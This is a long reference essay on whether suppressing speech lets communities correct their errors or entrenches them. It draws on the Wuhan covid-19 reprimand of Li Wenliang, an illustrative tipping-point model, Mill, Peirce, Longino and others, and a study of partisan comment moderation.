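# Does suppressing harmful discussion let a community correct its errors, or entrench them?

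## What the question asks

Communities of every kind limit what their members may say. Governments jail people, journals reject papers, moderators delete posts and colleagues shun one another. The people who impose these limits usually believe they are preventing harm, and sometimes they are wrong. The question is whether a community that silences someone by mistake tends to discover the mistake, or whether the silencing makes the mistake harder to discover. This is a problem in social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things.

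The first weeks of covid-19 in the Chinese city of Wuhan show why people answer this question differently. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist at Wuhan Central Hospital, told a chat group of his medical-school classmates that seven people with links to a local seafood market had SARS, the coronavirus disease that killed nearly 800 people in 2003. He was not quite right, because the virus was new, and he later told the group that its type was still uncertain. On 1 January Wuhan police announced that they had "taken legal measures" against eight people for spreading rumours, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus ‘rumour’ crackdown by Wuhan police slammed by China’s top court*. Two days later officers summoned Li and gave him a written reprimand. They told him that his untrue statements were illegal and that his behaviour "seriously disrupts social order",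 in the translation by the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC). They asked whether he could stop, and he wrote "Yes" and added a fingerprint.

Meanwhile, the city's health commission was telling the public that it had found no clear sign of the disease passing between people. In a 10 January statement quoted by The Washington Times (2020), it repeated this and added that no medical staff had caught the disease. According to the chronology in the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, Chinese authorities confirmed on 20 January that the virus passed from person to person and had infected medical workers. They closed off the city on 23 January. Li, who had entered hospital with symptoms on 12 January, died on 7 February.

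One can read this as a mistake that a community corrected fairly quickly. The official line on transmission lasted about three weeks. On 28 January a judge, writing on the social media account of China's Supreme People's Court, argued that the police should have tolerated the message even though it was inaccurate, since people who believed it might have worn masks and avoided the market. In March an official inquiry found the reprimand inappropriate, and the police revoked it and apologised to Li's family (China Daily, *Probe finds reprimand of doctor inappropriate*).

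But the mistake also reinforced itself while it lasted. *Wuhan* (Cheng, 2026), a review of the political scientist Dali Yang's book of that name, reports that officials counted a case only if it was linked to the seafood market. That rule excluded many early infections and hid the disease's spread through the wider city, while the doctors who might have objected worked in what Yang calls an "organizational climate of silence". Much of the correction came from people whom the Wuhan authorities could not silence. Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, credits specialists in Hong Kong and Shenzhen who saw the risk of human transmission early, a team in Shanghai that shared the virus's genome with the world, and the discovery of infected travellers in Thailand and Japan. He also points out that officials had plenty of data by the new year and misread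 it, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from silencing doctors and how much from ordinary misjudgement.

The two readings correspond to two general predictions. The first is that wrongly silencing a claim is a small and temporary loss, because evidence builds up, somebody notices, and the community changes its mind. The second is that the error grows, because the community has silenced the people who would have pointed it out. Both have some merit, and Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) describe them in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*. They warn of a "self-reinforcing dynamic" in which censorship discourages challenges to the prevailing view, which produces a false consensus, which discourages dissent further. In the next paragraph they observe that in science "flawed ideas tend to get discarded" over time, and that many findings scientists at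 first vehemently denied won acceptance once the evidence became overwhelming.

### Terms

Suppression here means any act that penalizes or prevents saying something, from a moderator's deletion to prison. Clark and colleagues separate hard censorship, in which an authority uses its power to stop an idea from circulating, from soft censorship, which works through ostracism, public shaming or the threat of them. "Suppression" covers both. It also covers some acts that they don't count as censorship, such as a journal rejecting a paper for poor quality. They concede that such rejections are hard to tell apart from censorship in practice, since a reviewer who dislikes a paper's conclusion can exaggerate its flaws. The reviewer's motive matters less for correcting errors than the fact that readers do not see the paper.

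Harmful discussion is talk that a community believes will do damage. People who want to suppress it may have any of three reasons:

- They think the claim is false and that others will act on it. This was the charge against Li.
- They think it is true but dangerous. Clark and colleagues give the example of research that raises the risk of nuclear war or a pandemic.
- They expect outsiders to punish the community for it, whether or not it is true. A university may fear for its reputation, or a donor may threaten to withhold money.

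These reasons are often mixed, and the third can also be a reason against suppression. The judge who defended Li's message worried that punishing people for small inaccuracies would itself give "hostile overseas forces" an excuse to criticise China.

Someone who says a claim should go unsaid because saying it does harm, whether or not it is true, is appealing to consequences. The objection can be a sensible guide to what to say, but it isn't evidence about whether the claim is true. This matters because a community that silences a claim for its consequences can end up believing the opposite. Clark and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram in which most of the evidence counts against a proposition, but censors block so much of it that the published literature supports the proposition, without anyone having to lie.

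An orthodoxy is a belief, true or false, that members of a community are penalised for questioning. In one survey that Clark and colleagues cite, 468 psychology professors in the United States reported that their colleagues could not mention certain empirically supported conclusions without punishment. Some people who doubt an orthodoxy keep quiet, and others profess it anyway. Preference falsification is stating a view other than one's own in public because of social pressure.

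The two predictions involve different kinds of feedback. An error can set off responses that shrink it (negative feedback), as when a thermostat corrects a room's temperature, or responses that enlarge it (positive feedback). A community can have both, and which is stronger may depend on how far the error has already spread.

### A small model

The following arithmetic model illustrates that dependence. It was made for this reference, and its numbers are invented.

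Suppose that a share e of a community holds a false belief. In each period, multiply e by

1 + g(1 − h) − c(1 − f)(1 − e)

and stop at 1, when everyone holds the belief. Here g is how fast the error spreads when believers talk, and c is how strongly criticism corrects it. Suppression enters through two fractions: h is the fraction of error-spreading speech that the community silences, and f is the fraction of correcting speech that it silences. The last factor, 1 − e, is there because only people who do not hold the false belief argue against it. As the belief spreads, its critics become fewer.

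The belief neither grows nor shrinks when the multiplier equals 1, which happens when spread and correction balance:

g(1 − h) = c(1 − f)(1 − e)

Solving for e gives

tipping point = 1 − g(1 − h) / [c(1 − f)]

The tipping point is the share of people holding a false belief above which the belief spreads until everybody holds it. Below that share, there are enough critics to correct people faster than the belief spreads, so the error shrinks. A high tipping point is good because the community can recover even from errors that many of its members hold.

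The table compares a community that suppresses nothing with two that suppress discussion, using g = 0.10 and c = 0.25. The last column tracks a belief that half the community holds at the start.

| | h | f | Tipping point | Share of believers after 20 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Suppression falls mainly on the error | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Suppression falls mainly on criticism | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

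The same false belief, with the same number of initial supporters, nearly disappears in two of these communities and takes over the third. A moderator in the third community could point to real falsehoods she had removed, but the belief takes over because she removes more of the criticism.

Without suppression, the tipping point is 1 − g/c. Suppression multiplies g/c by (1 − h)/(1 − f), which raises the tipping point only if this factor is less than 1, so h must exceed f. In this sense, suppression helps only when it silences a larger share of the error than of the correction. Selectivity is how much more often suppression silences false claims than corrections.

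The effect of a community's rule depends on whether it bans a topic or a viewpoint. A topic ban keeps a subject out of a venue, whatever anyone says about it. If the ban falls equally on both sides, h equals f and the tipping point stays where it was, but opinion changes more slowly, and a complete ban stops it changing at all. A viewpoint ban forbids one side of a question and permits the other. It can move the tipping point a long way, upwards if the forbidden side is wrong and downwards if it is right.

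Even selective suppression slows the correction of small errors unless it is very selective. With the values of g and c above, an error that hardly anyone holds shrinks by about 15 per cent a period if nobody suppresses anything. Silencing 30 per cent of the error and 20 per cent of the criticism raises the tipping point from 0.60 to 0.65, but the small error then shrinks by only about 13 per cent a period. Suppression would speed its decline only if the share of the error silenced (h) were more than two and a half times the share of the criticism silenced (f).

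Among other simplifications, the model assumes that everyone is heard equally and leaves out the anger that a ban can provoke. It also measures how many people believe a claim, not how much harm the claim does, so it doesn't apply to an accurate recipe for a weapon, where the worry is that people will learn something true.

### Where people disagree

People who argue about suppression may be disagreeing about any of four things, and the model helps to keep them apart.

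They may disagree about how well open criticism corrects errors, which is to say how large c is compared with g. People in the tradition of John Stuart Mill trust open discussion. But suppose criticism is weak, and c is only 0.10, the same as g. Without suppression the tipping point is then zero, and every error grows, however few people hold it at first. Silencing half of the error and a fifth of the criticism would raise the tipping point to about 0.38, so in this community errors can shrink only under selective suppression. Huemer (2022), in *When to Suppress Speech*, argues for open debate but grants part of this worry. He notes that people who invent their stories can make them as entertaining as they like, while honest writers are limited to the facts.

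Huemer is much less accommodating on whether suppressors can be selective. He lists the Church's campaign against the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, the bans on criticising communism under communist governments, and the Nixon administration's attempts to silence Daniel Ellsberg during the Vietnam War. From these and similar cases he concludes that suppressors are "almost never promoting truth". The list is weak evidence for so broad a claim, because historians record famous failures but rarely write about successes such as a moderator deleting a fake cancer cure. His argument about what he calls penumbral suppression is better, because it does not rely on a choice of examples. When the boundary of a ban is vague, cautious people avoid true claims close to the forbidden ones, so f rises even if every official target is false. Huemer makes an exception for lies, such as the QAnon conspiracy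 posts, because he thinks it is easier to tell whether a speaker believes a claim than whether a sincere opinion is correct.

The model treats speech as either error or correction, but Li's message was both. It got the name of the disease wrong but was right that doctors should take precautions. Police who set out to remove only inaccurate statements would still have removed it.

People also disagree about whether a community's false beliefs affect what its suppressors choose to suppress. The model assumes they don't, since it holds h and f fixed. But suppose a community starts with the selective pattern in the table, h = 0.5 and f = 0.2, and its moderators gradually come to share the error, moving to h = 0.1 and f = 0.4. The tipping point drops from 0.75 to 0.40, and a belief that half the members hold, which had been dying out, begins to spread. Huemer expects something like this. He thinks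 that even an ideology that is mostly correct at the start will deteriorate once its critics are silent, because nobody challenges its more extreme versions and its supporters are tempted to ban whatever they cannot answer. He reasons from incentives and offers no measurements, but the market rule in Wuhan is a concrete case of officials using a mistaken belief to decide which evidence to count. Somebody who expects correction can reply that other institutions keep suppressors in check, as the court's judge tried to do. However, the court had no say over the punishments that local police imposed, and its article appeared eight days after the government had changed its position on transmission.

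The last disagreement is about whether silenced knowledge survives. In the model, a community that lifts its restrictions sets f to zero and gets its critics back at full strength. That is realistic if the critics have kept their records and skills, or if others have them elsewhere. It was true in Wuhan, where the silence was short and researchers in other cities were working on the same virus. Clark and colleagues expect some censored research to survive on blogs and social media, but they also fear that scholars who feel censored will leave their disciplines. If enough of them leave, c falls. If it halves from 0.25 to 0.125, the tipping point is 0.20 even after every restriction has been lifted. A false belief held by a third of the community, which would have died out before the suppression began, then spreads even though everyone is free to argue against it.

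## Open criticism as a way of correcting error

People who oppose suppression usually believe that if critics may speak, a community will correct most of its errors before they spread far. The classic argument is in Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that even a government that coerces people only when the public agrees has no right to silence them. His reasons cover three cases: the silenced opinion may be true, false, or partly true, which he thought the most common.

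### Mill's argument

For the case in which the silenced opinion may be true, Mill's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who silences an opinion may be wrong about it.
2. People correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. Experience is not enough, because somebody has to point out what the facts mean.
3. People are therefore entitled to rely on a belief only if others have been free to dispute it and have failed to refute it.
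4. Silencing critics takes away that freedom.
5. So a community that silences its critics loses its grounds for being sure that they were wrong.

Mill says that even our best-founded beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". His example is Newton's physics, which he thinks people could not trust so completely if nobody were allowed to question it.

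Mill also claims, too strongly, that all silencing of discussion assumes infallibility. An official might think a claim has one chance in ten of being true, and silence it anyway because she expects it to do great damage if it is false. Mill considers the similar objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, so they should be able to suppress dangerous doctrines on fallible judgement too. He answers that acting on a belief is very different from preventing anyone from refuting it. A government that levies a bad tax can still learn from its critics that the tax is bad, but it may never find out if it also bans criticism of the tax.

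This reply doesn't depend on the charge of infallibility, and it is the stronger argument. It still doesn't settle how much harm a particular ban does. Critics banned from one venue can speak in others, and a belief that has survived decades of criticism keeps that record after a ban. The community loses the chance to learn from later evidence and arguments, so the loss is greatest when the ban is complete and lasts a long time.

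Mill noticed that people in his day often defended a belief as too useful to question, whether or not it was true. He replied that a belief's usefulness is itself a matter of opinion, and people need to discuss it just as freely. They cannot discuss it fairly if one side may not say that the belief is false, since its truth bears on whether it is useful. This is a good answer to many appeals to consequences. A moderator who removes a claim as harmful, without deciding whether it is true, still relies on a judgement about harm, and removing the claim makes that judgement harder to check. Mill's answer works less well for dangerous truths, because people can see why publishing a recipe for a weapon might be a bad idea without disputing its accuracy.

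Mill's example of a partly true opinion is Rousseau's attack on civilisation. Educated people in the eighteenth century greatly admired modern science and literature, and Mill thinks they were on the whole nearer the truth than Rousseau. But Rousseau saw things they had missed, such as the worth of a simple life and the hypocrisy of polite society. A censor who kept only the more accurate view would have suppressed these truths. Li Wenliang's message to his classmates also mixed truth with error.

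Finally, Mill argues that even if the accepted opinion is entirely true, people who never hear it contested will come to hold it as a "dead dogma". They forget the reasons for it, and eventually much of what it means. Hearing teachers summarise the objections in order to refute them doesn't help much, because people need to hear an objection from someone who believes it. Mill makes an exception for mathematics, where he thinks there is nothing to be said on the wrong side. He adds that discussion can seldom be shut out entirely, and that when it gets in, beliefs held without reasons tend to "give way before the slightest semblance of an argument". So a community that silences a falsehood may leave its members worse at arguing against it, which would lower the strength of criticism (c) in the previous section's model.

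Mill's evidence for this is thin. He points out that Christians profess to believe that the poor are blessed and that people should give away their coats, but hardly any Christians live that way. That may be because nobody challenges these beliefs, but it may also be because the rules are very demanding.

Mill is much less optimistic about truth than people often suppose. He calls the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods". By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. The only advantage he grants a true opinion is that people will keep rediscovering it, until it reappears when it can escape persecution for long enough to gather strength. Mill therefore accepts part of both predictions with which this report began, because he thinks suppressed truths tend to return but may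 take centuries to do so.

He expected milder penalties to work differently. He thought the social disapproval of Victorian England led people to disguise their opinions rather than abandon them. Mistaken heresies survived along with correct ones, because nobody discussed them thoroughly enough to show which were wrong.

### Authority and inquiry

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce asks how people settle their opinions. He says that doubt is uncomfortable and that people struggle to escape from it into belief, a struggle he calls inquiry. Inquiry ends as soon as they reach a firm belief, whether or not the belief is true. If people only want to settle their opinions, it is not obvious why they should bother with evidence.

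A person can try clinging to what he already thinks and avoiding anything that might change his mind, which Peirce calls the method of tenacity. It tends to fail because people meet others who disagree and start to think that the others' opinions may be as good as their own. A community can deal with that by using the method of authority, in which an institution teaches approved doctrines, keeps people ignorant of any reason to doubt them, and frightens dissenters into silence. Peirce grudgingly respects how well this works. He says organised faiths have lasted for immense periods, and that all their creeds have changed, but too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime.

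Peirce thinks the method eventually fails because no institution can regulate opinion on every subject, and some people will always notice that other countries and ages have believed different things. These people then realise that they hold their own beliefs only because of where they happened to grow up. He therefore expects correction to depend heavily on contact with outsiders, as it did in Wuhan.

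For correcting errors, the most important difference between authority and science is that only science can be applied wrongly. When a state suppresses heresy, the only test of its success is what the state itself thinks, so in Peirce's words it "cannot pursue the method wrongly". A scientist tries to let her beliefs depend on something that nobody's opinion can alter. She can make mistakes in doing so, and other people can use the same method to point them out.

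Peirce does not think free discussion is enough to correct error. He describes another method, which he calls *a priori*, in which people talk without interference and settle on whatever seems "agreeable to reason". He thinks metaphysicians have mostly worked this way, and that their opinions have swung back and forth without reaching lasting agreement. If he is right, a community without censors can still fail to correct its errors because it doesn't test its opinions against observation. Mill also says that people need both discussion and experience, but he spends most of his chapter on discussion.

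Mill and Peirce also disagree about settled questions. Mill wanted someone to argue the opposing side when no real opponents were left, while Peirce thought further argument had no purpose once everyone was fully convinced. On Peirce's view, a question could reasonably stay closed until someone had an actual reason to doubt the answer. That is safe only if people with such reasons are willing to voice them, and Peirce knew that they often aren't. Where the law leaves speech free, he wrote, respectable society secures uniformity through "moral terrorism", and the greatest thinkers have never dared to say all that they thought. He concluded that this casts some initial doubt on every belief that society considers essential to its security. A taboo does make the silence of critics poor evidence that the protected belief is true, but it isn't evidence that the belief is false.

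### Criticism without unbiased critics

Mill admitted that free discussion often makes partisans more stubborn, because they reject a truth more violently when their opponents proclaim it. He placed his hopes in the calmer bystanders who listen to both sides. This was an early step towards the idea that a group can correct its errors even if many of its members can't correct their own.

Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher of science, used the word "criticism" in two senses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002). The first is the logical inference that a hypothesis is false if it implies a false prediction. The second is scientists' efforts to expose the failings of one another's theories. In both senses, criticism is a way of eliminating error, somewhat as natural selection eliminates unfit organisms. Mill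 thought that criticism could improve an opinion by adding what it lacked, whereas Popper thought its purpose was to eliminate false theories.

Scientists in such a system can be vain, ambitious and devoted to their own ideas. They don't have to be good at seeing their own mistakes, as long as they have rivals who enjoy pointing them out. A biased scientist may even be useful, because she will look harder for faults in a theory she dislikes. But the system does need a supply of rivals and some way for them to be heard.

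In *The Fate of Knowledge*, the philosopher Longino (2001) agrees that knowledge depends on critical interaction, and counts Mill, Peirce and Popper as her predecessors. But she thinks Popper made refutation look too simple, because people need further assumptions to connect any theory to the data, and different assumptions can lead them to different verdicts.

In Wuhan, a single patient who had caught the virus from a relative would have refuted the hypothesis that it could not pass between people. But the rule for counting cases required a link to the seafood market, so a patient who had never been near the market and had caught the virus at home was not counted. To correct the error, somebody had to challenge the assumption about which patients to count.

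Longino gives an example from biology in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*. Suppose researchers find that a certain hormone and a certain behaviour occur together. They will take this as evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour if they already assume that hormones regulate such behaviour, but not if they think the hormone is a by-product. Researchers seldom state such assumptions, and those who share one may not realise they are making it, so they need to hear from people who don't share it.

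Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, a paper of 1996, sets out four conditions that a community must meet if criticism is to do this work:

- It has recognised venues where people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
- It takes up criticism, so that its beliefs change over time in response. Merely tolerating dissenters is not enough.
- It has publicly recognised standards for judging theories and for deciding which criticisms are relevant. People may criticise these standards too.
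- Its members have equal intellectual authority, in the sense that agreement comes from critical dialogue among all the relevant perspectives and not from political power, economic power or the exclusion of dissenters.

Longino's last condition allows for differences in training and past record, so it does not give everyone an equal say about everything. In her later work she calls it "tempered" equality.

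These conditions make the case for open criticism a claim about institutions. Longino asks whether a community is arranged so that one person's bias will meet someone else's objection, not whether each scientist is free of bias. A community without censorship can fail this test, for instance if its journals print critical letters and nobody ever answers them. Suppression can do damage by closing a venue, as when a moderator deletes posts, or by ensuring that nobody takes up what a dissenter says, as when colleagues shun her but leave every venue open to her. In the previous section's model the strength of criticism was fixed, but on Longino's account it would rise and fall with these arrangements. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to find out how much difference the arrangements make, using models and experiments on group learning.

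Longino also notes that her conditions do not solve the problem of an assumption shared by everyone in a community, because nobody there will criticise it, however good the venues are. The assumption may even gain credit, because it seems to have survived a system that catches other errors. Her remedy is to require communities to be open to outside criticism, but she acknowledges that the people who could provide it may be too far away or not yet born.

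### The marketplace of ideas

Many people know the argument for free speech in a simpler form, in which ideas compete like goods in a market and the best ones win. In American law it goes back to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who dissented in 1919 when the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of anti-war activists. Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is the power of a thought to "get itself accepted in the competition of the market", and he called the arrangement an experiment. Strossen and Lukianoff point out in *Does free speech ‘inevitably’ lead towards truth?* that he never used the phrase "marketplace of ideas".

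Acceptance is a much weaker test than Mill's. Mill thought people could rely on a belief if its critics had been free to attack it and had failed. A belief can win acceptance without facing any competent critics, perhaps because it is flattering or because its supporters can afford more advertising. Mill also thought that ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging any question that isn't self-evident, so he is unlikely to have wanted consumers to decide which beliefs are true.

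Goldman and Cox (1996), in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, examined whether economic theory supports the market metaphor. They took the claim to be that people will possess more truth in total if only market forces regulate speech, and they concluded that it fails. The claim rests partly on a confusion about what competitive markets maximise. Such markets are good at supplying, roughly, what buyers are willing to pay for. Buyers who want accurate news may get it, but the market will supply gossip or reassurance just as efficiently to buyers who want those.

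Goldman and Cox also observe that people who pay for information don't know beforehand what they will be told, and may be unable to judge afterwards whether it was true. Unlike the buyer of a car that won't start, someone who buys a false account of a distant war may never find out. In special circumstances, sellers have to reveal the truth about their goods because buyers will assume the worst about anyone who keeps quiet. But this works only where buyers can verify what a seller discloses and somebody can punish lying, and Goldman and Cox doubt that such circumstances are common. They cite research suggesting that even in physics, where checking is a professional duty, a journal's error notice does little to stop the original mistake from spreading.

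The legal article *The Worst Test of Truth* argues that governments would hardly need to police fraud and regulate what companies tell their investors if real markets were good at identifying the truth.

These objections are convincing against anyone who thinks that truth will emerge if the authorities keep out of the way, but they don't show that the authorities would do better. Goldman and Cox themselves note that a state may have its own interests and may not be competent to identify truths. Strossen and Lukianoff, both prominent American defenders of free speech, say that hardly any serious advocate believes free speech guarantees truth. They regard it as necessary but not sufficient. Goldman and Cox end by comparing the market with an adversarial system, such as a trial, in which each side has an advocate and the jurors have to listen to both. This is close to what Mill wanted. He said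 that truth has a chance only to the extent that every side finds advocates who can get it a hearing, which a free market doesn't ensure.

### Knowing what people believe

Lukianoff also argues, in *Coronavirus and the failure of the 'Marketplace of Ideas'*, that it is valuable to know what people think even when they are wrong. He calls this the pure informational theory of freedom of speech, and it doesn't depend on criticism correcting errors. If 30 per cent of a population has a dangerous misconception about a disease, that is important to know. Forbidding people to say that vaccines cause autism would not make them vaccinate their children, he argues, and it would leave everyone else wondering why whole communities had stopped vaccinating.

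Lukianoff's view that it is nearly always better to know more about what people think is a useful supplement to Mill, since nobody can answer an objection without knowing that people hold it. A community that hides its errors may also misjudge how near they are to the tipping point. But this is a reason to find out what people believe, not necessarily to let them say it anywhere they like. An anonymous survey might measure that 30 per cent figure more accurately than a public argument, without giving the misconception a bigger audience. Lukianoff does not weigh the benefit of knowing what people think against the chance that some listeners will be persuaded.

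### Excluding bad work

Strossen quotes the law professor Melville Nimmer, who argued in 1984 that if acceptance by the public is not the best test of an idea, the only alternative is acceptance by some narrower group. Nimmer meant this as a warning, but Post (2024), also a law professor, embraces that alternative in *The Unfortunate Consequences of a Misguided Free Speech Principle*, at least for questions of knowledge. Post thinks the right judges are people trained in the relevant discipline.

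Post argues that universities produce knowledge partly by punishing incompetent speech. A scholar who does bad work may not get a job or tenure, and journals and funders will reject her manuscripts and proposals. A doctor who sincerely believes that hydroxychloroquine cures covid-19 has no right to treat patients on that basis. Post considers these penalties essential to academic freedom. He would apply a different rule to public debate, whose purpose he sees as democratic legitimacy rather than knowledge.

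The institutions that look most successful at correcting errors also reject much of what people submit to them. By the definition used here, each rejection is an act of suppression, though usually a mild one. This seriously challenges any simple case for open criticism.

Defenders of open criticism can reply that excluding a paper on its merits is different from forbidding a question. A journal that rejects a study because the sample was too small should be willing to publish the same conclusion from a larger one, whereas a journal that has ruled out the conclusion will reject the better study too. In the first case, critics know what evidence would change the community's mind and can look for it. Longino's conditions allow for this kind of exclusion, since one purpose of shared standards is to limit which criticisms a community has to address. Post likewise says that scholars must be free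 to criticise received truths, as long as they do it competently.

In *Two Millian Arguments*, Eigi (2012) applies the distinction to a difficult case. The philosopher Philip Kitcher had argued that there can be good reasons not to pursue some research on the biology of race and sex differences. He thought that researchers and the public tend to overrate the evidence for conclusions that disparage disadvantaged groups and underrate the refutations, so the debate is unfair and harms people who are already badly off. He did not favour an outright ban, because the public would see it as political censorship and might become more prejudiced.

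Eigi answers that scientists can deal with such research by applying Longino's conditions. If a research programme keeps repeating claims without responding to criticism of its methods and assumptions, other scientists may refuse to accept its results as knowledge. No outside body has to forbid the research, and anyone who can meet the criticisms may still take up the question. Eigi also reports an objection to Kitcher by Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin, that conscientious researchers who leave a subject alone may abandon it to people with fewer scruples. Voluntary restraint then silences the researchers most likely to correct the others. Kitcher replied that in some cases nobody else would take up the abandoned work, and that in others conscientious researchers could still criticise what the rest produced.

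In *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, Hicks worries that if a community needs many perspectives to notice its assumptions, Longino's account seems to require it to cultivate racist scientists, even Nazis. The usual response is that such people fail to take criticism into account. Hicks thinks this misses what is wrong with them, and that their odious moral views are sufficient reason to marginalise them. That may be right ethically, but it excludes people for their views rather than for the quality of their work. Mill would have said that the community then needs to be as sure about which views are odious as a censor needs to be about which are false.

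The distinction between merits and questions can also be hard to apply, because an author may be unable to prove that a hostile reviewer exaggerated her paper's faults. One could compare how reviewers treat equally weak papers with the opposite conclusion, but journals don't usually make that easy.

Even an honest reviewer may protect an error, because some scientific standards favour what the community already believes. Longino discusses a well-known list of such standards by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, which includes external consistency, or agreement with accepted theories in other fields. This standard is often sensible, since a paper that contradicts well-tested physics is probably wrong. But if the accepted theory is mistaken, a reviewer who applies the standard will mark down the papers that could correct it, even though she is judging them on their merits.

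## How suppression could make an error protect itself

A reviewer who marks down a paper for contradicting an accepted theory is using the theory to judge the evidence against it. People who decide that a claim is too harmful to express can make the same mistake with worse results, because nobody is then allowed to discuss the evidence. Several writers, most of them on blogs and internet forums between 2007 and 2020, have tried to explain how this damage could grow. They argued mainly from stories and analogies. Psychologists and economists have measured parts of what these writers described.

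### Using a belief to silence its critics

In 2019 the writer Jessica Taylor published a dialogue about an imaginary charity, People Against Drowning Puppies. The charity says it saved 2,170 puppies last year and spent $1.2 million, which is $553 a puppy. One character, Carter, has talked to former employees and thinks it saved only 138, at about $8,700 a puppy. When Carter announces this in the town square, another character, Quinn, objects that it is bad to say so whether or not it is true.

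Quinn reasons as follows:

1. The charity is a good one, so it ought to get more donations.
2. Carter's figure will make people donate less.
3. So by announcing the figure, Carter is causing puppies to drown.

Carter asks how Quinn knows that the charity is good. Quinn says the people there are nice and hardworking. Carter replies that they seem to have overstated their results almost sixteenfold, which is a reason to doubt that the charity is honest or effective. Quinn answers that Carter has already heard why it is bad to say that. This is circular, because Quinn relies on the charity being good to rule out evidence that it may not be.

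The charity's figure also distorts the estimate of harm. Suppose Carter's remark costs the charity $10,000 in donations. Someone who believes the charity's figure will think 18 puppies drowned as a result, but if Carter is right, about one did. The more a charity exaggerates, the more harmful it seems to correct the exaggeration. If the donors gave that money instead to a rival that could save a puppy for $2,000, Carter's remark would save about four puppies on balance.

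One can often detect this circle by asking whether the objection would still hold if the critic were right. The objection to publishing a recipe for a weapon still holds, since the recipe is dangerous only if it works. The Wuhan police's objection to Li Wenliang's message fails, because a warning about a real outbreak would have done good. Quinn's first argument fails too. Quinn's later argument, that even $10,000 a puppy is pretty good value, is better because it accepts something close to Carter's figure and could still be a reason for tact.

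Carter also argues, more generally, that someone who hides facts for a good cause should expect other people to do the same for theirs. The newspapers and history books that person uses to judge which facts are harmful will then be full of convenient omissions. How much this matters depends on how common the practice is, and the dialogue gives no reason to think it is universal.

The two characters agree on a compromise. A community may consider consequences when it writes its rules, but people may not appeal to consequences in the middle of an argument about the facts. For instance, the community might decide in advance that people's sex lives are off limits. Individuals may always keep things to themselves. The compromise helps because people who write a general rule don't know exactly which beliefs it will protect. It can still fail, since a town that is sure its charities are good might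 well adopt a general rule against disparaging charities. The programmer Jeff Kaufman also complained that Taylor had picked a case in which speaking out obviously does more good than harm.

Quinn defends a single belief. In *Uncritical Supercriticality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, describes how such beliefs multiply. People who admire an idea tend to accept other flattering claims about it. Their enthusiasm levels off if each claim they accept leads them to accept fewer than one more on average, but grows like a nuclear chain reaction if it leads to more than one. Yudkowsky thinks people can keep the number below one by questioning each new claim separately. They stop doing so once it feels disloyal to dispute anything said in the idea's favour, and he thinks the process is deadliest when criticism has become "a sin, or a gaffe, or a crime".

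Yudkowsky applies this to true ideas as well. Most possible arguments for a true belief are bad, so a community that protects the belief from all criticism will also protect the bad arguments. This would explain why Huemer expects even a mostly correct ideology to deteriorate once its critics are silent. Yudkowsky's examples are Stalin's Soviet Union and Nazi Germany, where people were supposed to report their own relatives for dissent. Both regimes were fanatical and intolerant of criticism, but we can't tell from these examples how far the intolerance caused the fanaticism.

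### When believers do the silencing

The model in the first section held fixed the share of criticism that a community silences (f) and the share of error that it silences (h). If Taylor and Yudkowsky are right, f should rise as the false belief spreads. In the simplest version, believers silence critics in proportion to their own numbers and nobody silences the error, so f = e and h = 0. The belief's share is then multiplied in each period by

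1 + g − c(1 − e)²

The factor 1 − e now appears twice, because as the belief spreads there are fewer critics and each of them is more likely to be silenced. Setting the multiplier equal to 1 gives

tipping point = 1 − √(g/c)

With the earlier values of g = 0.10 and c = 0.25, the tipping point falls from 0.60 to about 0.37. A false belief that half the community holds would nearly die out in open discussion, but now it reaches everybody after 11 periods.

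Suppression does little to protect a rare error, even when believers are the only censors. A belief held by 5 per cent of the community shrinks by about 13 per cent a period with this censorship and by about 14 per cent without it. Mistakes that start small will therefore stay small, and the danger comes from mistakes that more than a third of the members already hold.

The assumption that only believers silence anyone is also harsh. If the people who reject the false belief silence it in proportion to their own numbers, so that h = 1 − e, the tipping point is about 0.54, and rare errors die out faster than in open discussion. Most of the fall to 0.37 therefore comes from one side doing all the silencing.

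*Censoring Political Opposition Online* measures how biased real people are when they moderate. Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues recruited Americans who took a side on abortion and asked how far the cause was part of their identity. Two weeks later, in what looked like an unrelated task, 223 of them helped to moderate a supposedly real blog. Each read 15 pro-choice comments, 15 pro-life comments and 10 on other topics, and recommended which to delete.

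On average, participants deleted 25.6 per cent of the comments that opposed their side and 20.4 per cent of those that agreed with it. Among people who identified strongly with their cause, the figures were 29.6 and 15.8 per cent. Those who identified weakly treated the two sides almost equally. The strong identifiers also favoured their own side when judging inoffensive comments, so they weren't just reacting to rude opponents.

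The table puts these rates into the model, supposing that every moderator holds the false belief.

| Who does the silencing | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.60 |
| Moderators with the average bias in the experiment | 0.57 |
| Moderators who identify strongly with the belief | 0.52 |
| Believers only, in proportion to their numbers | 0.37 |

The measured bias is in the direction Taylor and Yudkowsky would expect, but far weaker than in the model's extreme case. The experiment may understate the problem, because it counts only deleted comments and leaves out people who see the deletions and decide not to post. It may also overstate the problem for factual errors, because it was about a moral dispute, and somebody who deletes an opponent's view of abortion might still let through a correction to a statistic.

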